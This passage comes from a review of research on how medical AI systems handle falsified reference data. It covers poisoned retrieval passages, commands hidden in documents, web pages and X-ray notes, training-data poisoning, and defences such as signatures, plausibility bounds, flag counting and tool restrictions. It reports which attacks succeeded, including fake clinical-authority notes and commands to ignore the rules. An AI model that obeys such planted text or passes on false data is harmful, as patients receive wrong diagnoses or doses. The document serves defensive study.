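| Harder questions, false reasoning | 68.0% | 30.9% |
| Questions about medical research, genuine passage | 48.1% | 69.7% |

DeepSeek's instructions for using a passage already included a general warning that the passage might be outdated or unsafe, but this did not prevent the damage. The figures for the harder questions are less certain because they come from only 85 and 97 test cases.

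Zhang and colleagues define the regression rate as the share of originally right answers that turn wrong. DeepSeek's accuracy fell by 31.7 points, from 86.4% to 54.7%, so its regression rate was at least 37% (31.7 divided by 86.4). The rate was 4% with a program, published alongside the benchmark, deciding when to rely on the supplied text.

The last row of the table is a control, in which retrieving genuine passages improved DeepSeek's accuracy by more than 21 points. A test with only false passages would make a model that ignores everything it retrieves look ideal, even though it would lose this benefit.

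One medically trained reviewer, who had not helped to build the benchmark, checked 196 of the false texts. The reviewer rated how hard the errors were to spot and gave the top score to 26 of the 28 reversed contraindications and none of the 28 outdated guidelines. Reversed contraindications are also the texts most like a false entry in a drug database. In 13 of the 196 cases, the supposedly false text supported the right answer, so a model that followed it would have answered correctly.

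### Hidden commands and false pages

Some tests use injected instructions rather than false facts. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, put harmful commands either in the user's message or in a document that the model had supposedly retrieved, such as a fake guideline update. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, rated the harm in each reply from 0 to 4. Lee and colleagues counted ratings of 2 or more as successful attacks and ratings of 3 or more as severe harm.

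They tested 13 open models, most released in 2023 or 2024. The table covers the largest model from each family, tested without any added defence.

| Model | Severe harm, command in the user's message | Severe harm, command in a document | Attack success, command in a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7% | 7.8% | 53.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 67.2% | 26.6% | 56.2% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 71.6% | 15.6% | 71.9% |
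| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.6% | 37.5% | 59.4% |
| Meditron 70B | 94.0% | 53.1% | 81.2% |
| BioMistral 7B | 94.0% | 39.1% | 59.4% |
| MMed-Llama 3 8B | 94.0% | 64.1% | 92.2% |

In tests of commands in documents, the result depends heavily on how harmful a reply must be to count. Qwen2.5-72B gave a harmful reply more than half the time, but a severely harmful one only 7.8% of the time. The measure also counts every harmful reply, even if the model would have given the same one to a clean question.

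These percentages are less precise than they look. The full benchmark has 9,697 cases, but only 67 test cases had a command in the user's message and 64 had one in a document. Lee and colleagues also counted all of the judge's unreadable verdicts, 27% of the total, as the worst outcome. They chose this as the cautious option for medicine, but it may exaggerate the harm. When a different Qwen model judged the same replies, it ranked the 13 models quite differently for commands in documents.

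An earlier experiment tested both false information and commands on the same systems. In *Emerging Cyber Attack Risks of Medical AI Agents*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) built an agent that could search the web and ran it with seven models. The agent searched a closed copy of the web, where the researchers had mixed false pages with real search results. GPT-4o had written the false pages, each about a product or service that did not exist, such as a charity offering grants to families of children who need a transplant. An attack counted as successful if the agent passed the false information on to the user.

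In another test, a web page about a real product contained a command to recommend that product above all others. The attack counted as successful if the product moved up the agent's list. Both success rates are percentages of all attacks.

| Model | Passed on the false page | Moved the product up |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 19% |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 75% | 36% |
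| GPT-4o-mini | 63% | 12% |
| OpenAI o1 | 58% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 | 30% | 7% |

False information succeeded more often than the command for every model. The two outcomes are not equally hard to achieve, because a product already at the top of the list cannot move up. Still, the result suggests that a defence against commands would not address the larger problem of false information.

Qiu and colleagues attribute Llama 3.2's low attack success rate to poor general ability rather than caution, since the model also struggled to follow instructions and use its tools. A low rate is therefore reassuring only if the model performs well when it isn't under attack. These agents also had little chance of recognising an invented charity as fake from what they had learned in training. A false potassium limit is different, because the model has almost certainly learned the true one.

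### Altered reports in a store of medical images

Most experiments so far have given the model the false text directly. A real attacker must also get the software to retrieve it. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested both steps with systems that read medical images. Such a system searches a store of earlier X-rays for the one most similar to the patient's, then gives that X-ray's written report to the model as a guide.

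The researchers sorted the stored images into 40 groups of similar pictures and added one image to each group. Small changes to the added image's pixels moved it closer to the middle of the group in the software's measure of similarity, so the software would retrieve it for many new X-rays. The researchers also had GPT-5 rewrite the accompanying report in ways a doctor might find believable, such as changing "acute" to "chronic", replacing a disease with one that looks similar, or postponing a follow-up scan. The false entries made up less than 1% of the store.

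The table shows accuracy on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays from one large hospital collection. On its scale, random guessing scores 0% and perfect answers score 100%, so 50% means that three-quarters of the answers were right. The first two columns are averages over different retrieval programs.

| Model | Intact store | Store with false entries | Only when a false entry was retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
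| GPT-5 | 73.2% | 65.1% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-Med | 65.9% | 53.4% | 23.3% |
| Claude 4.5 | 41.3% | 26.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 40.6% | 31.7% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 33.8% | 14.0% |

The average loss across all the tasks was 8.78%. This is small compared with the loss in tests where the model always saw the false text, partly because most questions did not retrieve a false entry. When a question did retrieve one, the answers were much worse, as the last two columns show, though part of that difference may be because the X-rays that retrieved false entries were harder to interpret.

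In *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025) had already reported larger losses in tests that used older models and paired images with reports that contradicted them. F1, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of positive cases it finds, fell by up to 27.66%.

Image retrieval is harder to attack than a drug or lab-value lookup in one respect, because the attacker does not know which X-rays doctors will submit and has to make a false entry resemble many of them. The normal range for potassium has a fixed place in the database, so every question about adult potassium should retrieve the same entry. An attacker who can edit that entry does not need to manipulate the search.

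### How far the results carry over

The chance that a false entry causes a wrong answer in a given lookup is the product of three probabilities: that the store contains a relevant false entry, that the software retrieves it, and that the model then gives a wrong answer because of it. MedMisBench, MPIB and the tests with false passages estimate only the last. If the store contained a relevant false entry for one lookup in 1,000, the software always retrieved it, and it misled the model 60% of the time, about six answers in 10,000 would be wrong. But if the false entry were the potassium limit, all the errors would affect patients who had a potassium test.

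The experiments above add sentences, passages, commands or whole web pages, or rewrite a report. None changes only the number in a stored laboratory range or drug entry. The ClashEval experiment comes closer because it multiplied drug doses in passages from a reference work, but those passages were prose, and the models it tested are now several generations old.

A bare number could mislead models more or less often than these texts. It might do so less often because it contains no argument, and the false passages succeeded partly because they argued for a particular wrong answer. It might do so more often because it contains fewer signs that something is wrong, and developers tell models to rely on their tools. The 65.2% success rate for plain statements in MedMisBench suggests that a false claim can mislead a model without being attributed to an official source.

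Using multiple-choice questions is probably a smaller problem. Zhang and colleagues also removed the options and had DeepSeek write short answers to a sample of 504 questions, though they could score only 282 of them. Average accuracy across the seven sets of questions was 78.8% when the model answered directly and 60.2% when it used the retrieved text. This gap of about 19 points was almost the same as with multiple choice.

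The age of the models is a larger problem. The newest ones in these tests, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, date from the first half of 2026, and companies have released much stronger models since. Greater ability might help, as it tended to in the study of discharge notes. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best clean accuracy in MedMisBench and one of the highest attack success rates, so knowing more medicine may not make the latest models resist false data.

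### A direct test of false ranges

A more direct test would give a model the same patient results with different reference ranges and change nothing else. The range should be returned by a tool call, in the format a real laboratory database uses, and the user should ask an ordinary question without hinting that anything is wrong.

Take adult potassium at a hospital whose true range is 3.5–5.0 mmol/L. The test uses four patient results, 4.2, 5.2, 6.4 and 7.0, and combines each with four ranges:

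| Version | Range supplied | Results that a trusting model misreads |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.5–5.0 | none |
| Slightly shifted | 3.5–5.3 | 5.2 |
| Grossly shifted | 3.5–6.5 | 5.2 and 6.4 |
| Legitimately different | 3.5–5.3, at a second hospital that really uses it | none |

The results 4.2 and 7.0 are controls because they get the right label under every version of the range. If a model misreads them, the false range is not the cause.

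Each range appears once as bare numbers and once with a label that gives the hospital, the patient group and the last approved change. The label on the slightly shifted range shows that the hospital approved a limit of 5.0 and that somebody later changed it to 5.3 without approval. The label on the second hospital's range shows that 5.3 is the approved limit there.

A model can tell these two versions apart only if the input includes labels. Without labels, testers should record how often the slight shift causes a wrong reading, but they should not count a failure to flag it as the model's error, since nothing in the input would justify suspicion.

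Four results, four ranges and two kinds of label make 32 prompts for each blood test. Fifty blood tests would need 1,600 prompts, or 8,000 if the testers ran each prompt five times to measure random variation. They should first ask the model for each range without a lookup, to find out which false ranges it could have recognised. The same design works for drugs, with a prescribed dose in place of the patient's result and a maximum dose in place of the range.

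Every reply then needs three scores:

- **Reading:** whether the model labels the patient's result correctly by the hospital's true range.
- **Flagging:** whether it tells the user that a false range looks doubtful.
- **False alarms:** whether it doubts a range that is true or legitimately different.

Detecting the false entry and interpreting the result have to be scored separately because a model can flag the limit of 6.5 as wrong and still call a potassium of 6.4 normal. It can also use its own limit without flagging the error, which gives the right reading but leaves the false entry in place for the next patient.

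Accuracy alone would also reward the wrong behaviour. The table shows how many of the 16 combinations of result and range four imaginary models would read correctly:

| How the model behaves | True | Slight shift | Gross shift | Legitimately different | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the supplied range | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| Always uses 5.0 from memory | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
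| Uses 5.0 only if the supplied limit is implausible | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| Also checks the label, where there is one | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

A model that ignores every local range scores 15 out of 16, the same as one that rejects only the implausible limit. The first model does well because half of the ranges in the test are false. In a real database nearly all of them would be true, so ignoring them would cause far more errors than it prevented.

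Measuring the false-alarm rate requires the largest sample. Genuine ranges far outnumber falsified ones, so even a low rate would produce more false alarms than real warnings. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, testers would need to check about 3,000 different genuine ranges with no false alarms. Fifty blood tests with two genuine versions of the range each provide only 100, so most of the rest would have to come from the databases of many real laboratories.

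## Checks on the data that do not rely on the model

A hospital can catch many false reference values before a model reads them, using checks that are mostly older than language models. Some detect that a table has changed since somebody approved it. Others detect unlikely values or a sudden drop in the number of results the laboratory labels as abnormal.

### Fingerprints and signatures

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a standard formula computes from a file. TRUD, a British National Health Service website that distributes reference files for health software, publishes a 64-character hash for every release, computed with the formula SHA-256. To check a downloaded file, a hospital runs the same formula on it and compares the result with the published code. If even one digit in the file has changed, the codes will differ, and nobody knows a practical way to make a false file with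 the same code as the true one.

An attacker who can replace the file on the website can probably replace the published code as well. A digital signature protects against this. The publisher computes the signature from the file with a secret key, and the hospital checks it with a matching public key that it obtained earlier. Without the secret key, an attacker cannot sign a false file. TRUD used to supply signature files with its releases but now offers them only through its API. The old checking software was cumbersome and ran only on Windows, and Microsoft had stopped supporting it.

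Once a hospital has loaded the file into a database and adapted it, the publisher's code is no longer enough, and the hospital needs a code computed from its own approved table. After the laboratory director approves the intervals, software computes this code and stores it on a separate system, where the people who run the database cannot change it. The software computes the code again every night or before every lookup. If somebody has changed the potassium limit from 5.0 to 6.5 mmol/L, the new code will not match the stored one, and the software can restore the approved version.

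This comparison catches a change to 5.3 as reliably as a change to 6.5, because it does not depend on whether the value is plausible. It also catches deletions. It misses a value that was already false when the director approved the table. It also misses a change to the reply on its way from the database to the model, unless the database signs each reply too.

A signature proves where data came from but doesn't prove that they are true. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from security agencies in four countries, acknowledges the same limit in a related technique, labels that record a media file's origin and edits. Practice Fusion, the records company that took an opioid maker's money for a pain alert, could have signed that alert with a valid key.

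### Versions and permission to edit

A fingerprint shows that something has changed, but not what changed or who changed it. The NSA guidance therefore recommends that each person who revises a dataset sign the revision, and that organisations record all changes in a signed ledger that allows additions but no edits. Such a ledger would have helped the Boston hospital where a lead-testing alert failed and investigators never learned who had changed the rule.

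Keeping every version also lets software list the differences between a new release and the last one. This comparison is probably the best check for deletions. Someone reading only the new release would not see that a warning about fluconazole and warfarin is missing, but the list shows it as a removed line. Commercial drug databases change too often for a pharmacist to read every difference, so the software should list dangerous changes first: removed interactions, higher maximum doses, and changed units or dose frequencies. A false entry for a new drug is harder to spot because it has no older version to compare with.

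Restricting who can write to the tables makes unauthorised changes less likely. If one specialist proposes a change and another has to approve it, a single dishonest employee or stolen password is no longer enough to change a value. The second person can still approve a false limit in a hurry, particularly if it is believable. The program that loads suppliers' updates also needs write permission, and it makes far more changes than any person does. A language model that only looks up values does not need this permission.

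### A second source and plausibility bounds

The checks above compare a table with its earlier versions. To find an error that was there from the start, a hospital has to compare the value with something else.

Reference data can be checked against a second database, but two uncorrupted sources can disagree. *Numerical and Interpretive Comparability of Optical and Mechanical Coagulation Analyzers* gives reference intervals for thrombin time, a blood clotting test, of 14 to 21 seconds on one machine and 10.3 to 16.6 seconds on another. A result of 18 seconds is therefore normal on the first machine and prolonged on the second. A program that compared the intervals without accounting for the machines would report a conflict where none exists.

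Two sources can also agree because they share an error. If two drug databases each have a false entry for one drug in 1,000, and the errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same drug once in a million. But if half of each database's errors come from the same manufacturer's document, both will be wrong for about one drug in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. Checking more databases that copied the same document would not help detect these shared errors.

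A laboratory can check its stored reference ranges against its own patient results, which no publisher controls. *A Novel Tool for the Rapid and Transparent Verification of Reference Intervals* (Hoffmann, Klawitter and colleagues, 2024) presents free software for this called reflimR. The software first uses the shape of the results to decide which type of distribution fits them. It then repeatedly trims the extreme values, many of which come from sick patients, and estimates the limits from the rest. Finally, it compares these limits with the stored ones and shows the difference in traffic-light colours.

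*Verification of reference intervals for routine biochemical tests using the reflimR*, a Turkish study, describes reflimR as stricter than the usual check on 20 healthy people, which can miss an interval that is too wide. The software should easily detect an upper potassium limit of 6.5, but a limit of 5.3 might be close enough to its estimate to pass. Clinical decision limits, such as the one for troponin, can't be checked this way because they depend on patients' outcomes.

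Plausibility bounds are a cruder check. For example, they might require the upper potassium limit for adults to fall between 4.5 and 5.7 mmol/L. The software has to convert each value to a standard unit before applying the bounds. It can also check that related fields are consistent, for instance that a single dose does not exceed the daily maximum, or that methotrexate for arthritis is never scheduled daily. Somebody has to write the bounds and store them separately from the tables they protect, because an attacker who can edit both will widen the bounds.

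The table applies three of these checks to the potassium limit, assuming that the true value is 5.0.

| Alteration | Fingerprint of the approved table | Comparison with patient results | Bounds of 4.5 to 5.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed to 6.5 in the hospital's table after approval | catches | catches | catches |
| Changed to 5.3 in the hospital's table after approval | catches | may miss | misses |
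| Already 6.5 in the supplier's signed release | misses | catches | catches |
| Already 5.3 in the supplier's signed release | misses | may miss | misses |
| Changed to 6.5 in the reply to the model | misses | misses | catches, if applied to the reply |

### Counting the flags

The fourth row is the hardest case, but even a false limit that looks plausible changes how many patients get a warning, and a laboratory can count those warnings.

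Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 potassium tests a day and normally flags 5% of them as high. If the results are independent, the number of flags follows a binomial distribution. With *n* tests and flag probability *p*, the average is *np* = 50 and the standard deviation is √(*np*(1 − *p*)) = √47.5, or about 6.9. On most days the count will be between 36 and 64.

Suppose somebody then raises the limit to 6.5, and the count falls by 40 to 10. That is 5.8 standard deviations below the average, and the chance of such a low count on an ordinary day is about three in a trillion. Real counts vary more than this calculation assumes, because sick patients have repeated tests and the mix of patients changes at weekends. Even if the true standard deviation were twice as large, a fall of 40 would justify an immediate check.

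A smaller change takes a little longer to detect. If 20 of the 50 high results lie between 5.0 and 5.3, a false limit of 5.3 reduces the daily count to 30. This is 2.9 standard deviations below the average, which is suspicious but could be chance. Over a week, the laboratory would expect 350 flags, with a standard deviation of about 18, but would see only 210. The shortfall grows in proportion to the number of days, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. Counting can therefore expose a plausible limit that passes every check on the value itself.

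The laboratory has to choose its alarm threshold carefully. If it monitored 500 common tests and investigated every fall of three standard deviations or more, chance would produce about two false alarms every three days. A threshold of four standard deviations would reduce this to about one every two months, and a fall from 50 to 10 would still trigger the alarm.

High and low flags need separate counts. Otherwise someone could raise both limits, and new low flags would replace the missing high ones in the total. Separate counts for men and women would help reveal swapped ranges. The comparison should also use a fixed past period, not just the previous few weeks, because changes can be gradual. The Boston amiodarone alert faded so slowly that each month looked much like the one before.

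These checks do not work for a rarely ordered test. If doctors order a test four times a month and 5% of results are normally high, the laboratory expects 0.2 high flags a month, and 81% of months will have none even with a correct limit. If a false limit removed every high flag, the laboratory would need 59 results in a row without one, or about 15 months of data, before the chance of such a run under a correct limit fell below 5% (0.95<sup>59</sup> is 0.048). For a chance below one in 1,000, it would need 135 results, or nearly three years of data.

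If the false limit came from a supplier, hospitals could detect it sooner by pooling their counts. But pooling would hide an edit made to only one hospital's table.

### Limits on what an AI agent can reach

Hospitals can also restrict the software around the model. In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) tested how much this helps, using an application that writes medical reports, including reports for patients with suspected Covid-19. The test used invented patients with real chest X-rays.

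In the original design, a single agent had access to every tool and all the data. The application also assembled the model's input on the user's computer, where a user with the right software could alter it. Kearns redesigned the application to use four agents. One planned the work, one found the patient's record, one looked for similar X-rays and one wrote the report. Each agent could use only the tools on its approved list. The hospital's server now assembled the input, and a filter compared the request with 55 known attack phrases and a list of suspicious words.

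Kearns attacked both designs, running each on five models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and three from OpenAI (GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano). Each model faced 20 attacks through each of three routes: notes attached to the stored X-rays, free-text fields in the patient's record, and messages from the user's computer. The redesign had closed the third route, so Kearns tested that route only on the original. The original design had 300 trials in total and the redesign had 200. An attack succeeded if it changed the output in the way the attacker intended.

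The redesign reduced the success rate from 31% to 10% for the poisoned store of X-rays and from 42% to 25% for the patient's record. Messages from the user's computer had succeeded 59% of the time. The redesign also raised the share of ordinary reports that met all the accuracy criteria from 72.5% to 86.5% (400 reports from each design), although the reports took longer to produce.

The benefit depended heavily on what the attacker wanted:

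| Goal of the attack | Trials per design | Success, original | Success, redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis, through the stored X-rays | 50 | 48% | 20% |
| Change the diagnosis, through the patient's record | 30 | 77% | 73% |
| Disclose data or hidden instructions | 70 | 13% | 4% |
| Trigger unintended tool use | 25 | 28% | 0% |
| Replace the report | 25 | 40% | 0% |

Of the 35 attacks that still succeeded, 32 changed the Covid-19 diagnosis or its stated probability. Restricting an agent's tools can prevent it from sending patient data to a stranger, even if an attacker persuades it to try. But the agent that writes the report must be able to state a diagnosis, so these restrictions do not stop it from stating the wrong one.

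Attacks that imitated clinical authority were the most persistent. A note in the X-ray store that claimed a verified correction by the radiology department, with an invented ticket number, still worked on four of the five models. Two fake doctors' notes that dictated a Covid-19 probability worked on all five models in both designs. The filter rejected only two of the 20 attacks made through the patient's record, both crude commands to ignore or override the rules.

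Every attack in the experiment was an instruction hidden in the data, so the results do not show how often the redesign would stop an altered value, such as a false potassium limit. It would probably stop these less often, because a bare number contains nothing for the filter to recognise and the agent is supposed to use the limit. Kearns also left out malicious MCP servers and notes that the approved lists would not detect a server that changed what an approved tool does.

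The results have other weaknesses. Each attack ran only once per model and design, and the models were small and cheap. Kearns alone judged the outcomes, knowing which design had produced them. The grouping by goal came after the results were known. It is also unclear which parts of the redesign mattered. Of the 43 attacks it stopped, the filter accounts for at most six and the approved lists for another six.

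### Leaving the comparison to ordinary software

Kearns suggests, but did not test, a defense against the remaining attacks. Ordinary software would write the clinical values into the report after the model finishes, replacing anything the model wrote there. It would then compare the model's text with those values and send any contradiction to a person for review.

For a laboratory result, the software would look up the limit, confirm that the result and the limit use the same unit, and compare the two numbers. It would label a potassium result of 6.4 "high" if the limit were 5.0. The model could explain what a high potassium means, but it couldn't change the label. A hidden command to call every result normal would have no effect on the software, which reads only the numbers, and the model could no longer make a mistake in the comparison.

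However, the program applies whatever limit it is given, even a false one. Given a limit of 6.5, it labels 6.4 as normal every time, whereas a model might have detected the error. A model that receives only the word "normal" cannot do so. The software should therefore check the limit against its bounds first, then pass the model the limit and its origin along with the label.

In *From Guardrails to Compilers*, Zheng, Chua and colleagues propose extending this approach to entire clinical questions. Software would translate a doctor's request into a plan of database queries and model calls, and check fixed rules at each step. In their main example, a doctor asks for treatment options for a patient with bowel cancer. The model might suggest cetuximab, which does not suit tumours with an activating KRAS mutation. A rule that links the mutation, the type of drug and the recommendation would detect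 the forbidden combination, and the software would issue a warning instead of the recommendation. Another rule would compare a prescribed dose with the patient's latest kidney test.

The rules would come in numbered packages, and each hospital would fix the version it uses. Staff could test a new package on past patients before using it, and a tamper-evident log would record which rules applied to each decision. A doctor could override a less strict rule by giving a reason and signing it.

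This is a proposal from a 2026 workshop, and nobody has built the system. Zheng and colleagues accept that many guidelines are too ambiguous to turn into fixed rules. The rules are also reference data. If somebody deletes the rule about KRAS mutations, the software will approve cetuximab for patients with the mutation, and its record of the decision will look normal. Testing on past patients could reveal the deletion if some of them had the mutation.

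### Checking the replies from tools

Faults in the tools that an agent uses are a related problem, with better evidence on what a program can do about them. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, gave agents tasks in a simulated health record, such as finding a patient's latest test result or adding an order. Their test, MedToolFault, introduces six kinds of fault:

- the tool no longer accepts a search term that used to work
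- the service fails temporarily
- the reply is out of date or incomplete
- the reply concerns a different patient
- two sources disagree, one of them with only a preliminary result
- a request to change the record times out, so the agent cannot tell whether the change went through

The main experiment used eight small open models, one of them in two modes. The researchers counted a task as a safe success only if the answer was right, the agent had made every required change to the record, and it had made no forbidden ones. On tasks that a model could complete when there was no fault, it failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of the runs with a fault, depending on the model.

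MedGuard is a program that sits between the agent and the tools. It fetches the data again from an authoritative copy, confirms that they belong to the right patient, and selects final results over preliminary ones. If a request times out, it compares the record from before and after the request and repeats the request only if nothing new has appeared. On the tasks that each model could normally complete, MedGuard raised safe success by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points.

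It did not always make the record safer. The table shows five of the models. For each model, safe success covers 806 runs with a fault, including tasks the model could not do even without faults. The last two columns count forbidden changes in the 202 runs that required a change to the record.

| Model | Safe success alone | Safe success with MedGuard | Runs with forbidden changes, alone | Runs with forbidden changes, with MedGuard |
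|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.2% | 75.9% | 36 | 13 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 47.5% | 75.6% | 73 | 48 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.5% | 46.0% | 67 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6% | 13.5% | 125 | 174 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.7% | 14.1% | 22 | 71 |

Forbidden changes also rose for two other models, Llama and Phi, which were poor at these tasks to begin with. An agent that gives up early doesn't change the record, so MedGuard probably increased forbidden changes by helping these models get further into the tasks.

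In a later test, Zhan and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 tasks based on another set of patient records. MedGuard eliminated the model's forbidden changes, but safe successes fell from 481 to 297 out of 732. MedGuard replaced detailed error messages with a general notice that verification had failed, so the model repeated the same invalid request and never made the required change. A check that blocks a suspicious reference value could cause a similar problem if it did not explain why.

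These were operational faults in patient records, not deliberate changes to reference data, and larger models might cope with them better. MedGuard also depends on a correct authoritative copy. It failed all 60 runs with each of four models when a completed change was temporarily invisible in that copy. If the authoritative copy wrongly gave 6.5 as the potassium limit, fetching it again would return the same wrong value.

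### Screening answers against a knowledge graph

A hospital can also check what the model writes. Alber, Yang and colleagues (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025) developed a screen for this after poisoning the training data of small models. They used GPT-3.5 to write 50,000 false medical articles, which cost less than $100, and mixed some of them into the training text. Replacing just 0.001% of the text made the models more likely to produce harmful statements. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, 2025) put the increase at 4.8%. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so those tests did not reveal the poisoning.

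Three common remedies did not significantly reduce the harm: telling the model to follow the best evidence, giving it relevant research abstracts, and training it further on correct answers. But the models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the first two remedies might work better on a modern chatbot.

The screen checks passages against a knowledge graph and leaves the model unchanged. GPT-4 first breaks each passage into simple claims, each with two medical terms and a relationship, such as "aspirin may treat headache". Another program matches the terms to the nearest entries in the graph, such as "lung carcinoma" for "lung cancer", then checks whether the graph contains the claimed relationship. If the claim is negative, such as "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke", the program reverses the result. The screen flags a passage as potentially harmful if any of its claims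 fails this check.

The screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. Those figures look good partly because harmful passages were so common in the test. The accuracy reported in Alber and colleagues' supplement, 78.1%, implies that about 70% of the passages were harmful and that the screen also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. If only 50 of 1,000 passages were harmful, the screen would catch about 46 of them but also flag around 500 harmless ones, so fewer than one in ten warnings would be correct.

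Many of those false alarms presumably come from gaps in the graph, because the screen marks a true relationship as false if the graph lacks it. The graph had 416,302 relationships, of types such as "may treat" and "may cause". These relationships don't include numbers, so the screen would catch a claim that a drug treats the wrong disease but not a false potassium limit or maximum dose.

If somebody added a false relationship to the graph, the screen would pass the matching false claim, and if somebody removed a true one, it would flag correct advice. An attacker could do either without access to the hospital, because software compiled the graph from research papers and abstracts in PubMed, the US government's database of medical literature. Yang and colleagues showed with Scorpius that a single fabricated abstract can distort such a graph. *KEPo* (2026) describes an attack on systems that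 retrieve from graphs, including a medical one, which presents a false fact as a newer development of a true one.

PubMed was also an important source of medical text in the models' training data. A fabricated paper could therefore introduce the same error into both the model and the graph, so their agreement would not show that a claim was true. A graph that experts had curated separately would be safer but not necessarily more useful. The researchers also tried a large medical vocabulary maintained by the US government, but it contained too few relationships to link appendicitis with removal of the appendix.

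### What the law requires

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, requires hospitals and insurers to protect electronic patient information from improper alteration. It does not directly cover the tables of reference intervals that doctors and software use to interpret patients' records, because those tables contain no patient information.

The federal regulations for clinical laboratories, known as CLIA, require a laboratory to verify that a manufacturer's reference intervals suit its own patients before it starts using the manufacturer's test. The laboratory must also make its intervals available to whoever ordered the test. But CLIA does not require a fingerprint of the approved table of intervals.

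Makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet must also give the US Food and Drug Administration a plan for handling security flaws. This requirement covers a clinical language model only if the product counts as a medical device. US law exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided they can review the basis for the advice themselves. Artsi and colleagues describe the US and European rules for these models as unclear, including on who is liable when a recommendation causes harm.

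Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their output, including through poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. A false limit in a lookup table could count as such an input, though it is not training data. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is, or is part of, a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment.

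These duties do not apply yet. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Meanwhile, EU medical device law requires manufacturers to specify the security measures their software needs, including protection against unauthorised access. According to *Medical LLMs Exposed to Prompt Injection Risks*, existing regulations do not require developers to test how a model behaves under attack.

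## Making the model question what it is given

Data checks miss some false values, and the model rarely flags them unless prompted to. The simplest remedy is to add a line to the prompt warning that the information may be wrong.

### Warnings in the prompt

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested a warning on six models. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the warning was a single line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate. The researchers wrote 300 simulated patient cases, each with one invented detail: a laboratory test, a physical or X-ray sign, or a disease. A response counted as an error if the model elaborated on the invented detail, for instance by explaining a disease that does not exist. Without the warning, models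 made this error in 50% to 82% of cases. The warning lowered the average error rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, from 53% to 23%. Making the models' output less random had no significant effect.

The false detail was in the description of the patient, not in a reference source. The model had nothing true to recall about it, as with the invented charities in Qiu and colleagues' experiment. A false potassium limit should be easier to doubt, because the model can recall the true one. But a limit from a hospital database may look more trustworthy than an odd term in a case description.

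GPT-5, a newer model, was easier to fool, but the warning helped it more. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 accepted the invented detail in 65% of runs without a warning prompt and 7.67% with one. The warning had about as strong an effect on GPT-5.5 in Jeripity Venkata's test. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a smaller benefit from a September 2026 study of 20 models. Brief safety reminders cut potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the models improved. That experiment used prepared clinical instructions and did not measure harm to patients.

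A fixed warning is the same for every lookup, so it gives the model no information about which entry is false. It may just make the model more likely to object to everything, a problem that Pradhan and Goley found with their own warnings. The error rates for invented details do not show whether this happens, because they do not count how often a warned model rejects a rare but genuine test. A warning is easy to add and worth including, but developers should measure its effect on true entries before they rely on it.

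### Choosing between two guidelines

A developer could instead show the model two sources and ask which is more trustworthy. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues tested this by giving 21 models 500 hospital cases, each with a genuine guideline excerpt and a copy containing one harmful or misleading change. The models chose the altered copy in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

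The average hides a large difference between kinds of change:

| Change in the altered copy | Share of decisions that chose the genuine excerpt |
|---|---|
| Marked as an old, archived version | 93% |
| Invented citation added | 66% |
| Command to the model added | 62% |
| Recommendation reversed | 60% |
| Allergy information removed | 54% |
| Contraindication removed | 54% |
| Dose, frequency or duration changed | 52% |
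| Drug warning removed | 42% |

The models were good at noticing a visible label but close to guessing when the medical content changed. In one example of a changed dose, the blood thinner enoxaparin went from 1 mg/kg every 12 hours to 1.5 mg/kg every 8 hours, which more than doubles the daily total. (The study's abstract gives higher failure rates for the safety-critical changes than these figures from its appendix, between 54% and 62%.)

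The order of the excerpts influenced the models' choices more than what the excerpts said. The models chose the first excerpt in 72.7% of decisions, so they were right 82.3% of the time when the genuine excerpt came first and 36.7% when it came second. GPT-4o-mini chose the first excerpt 96% of the time. When the corruption was a removed warning, 11 of the 21 models scored exactly 40%, possibly because they detected no difference and chose by position.

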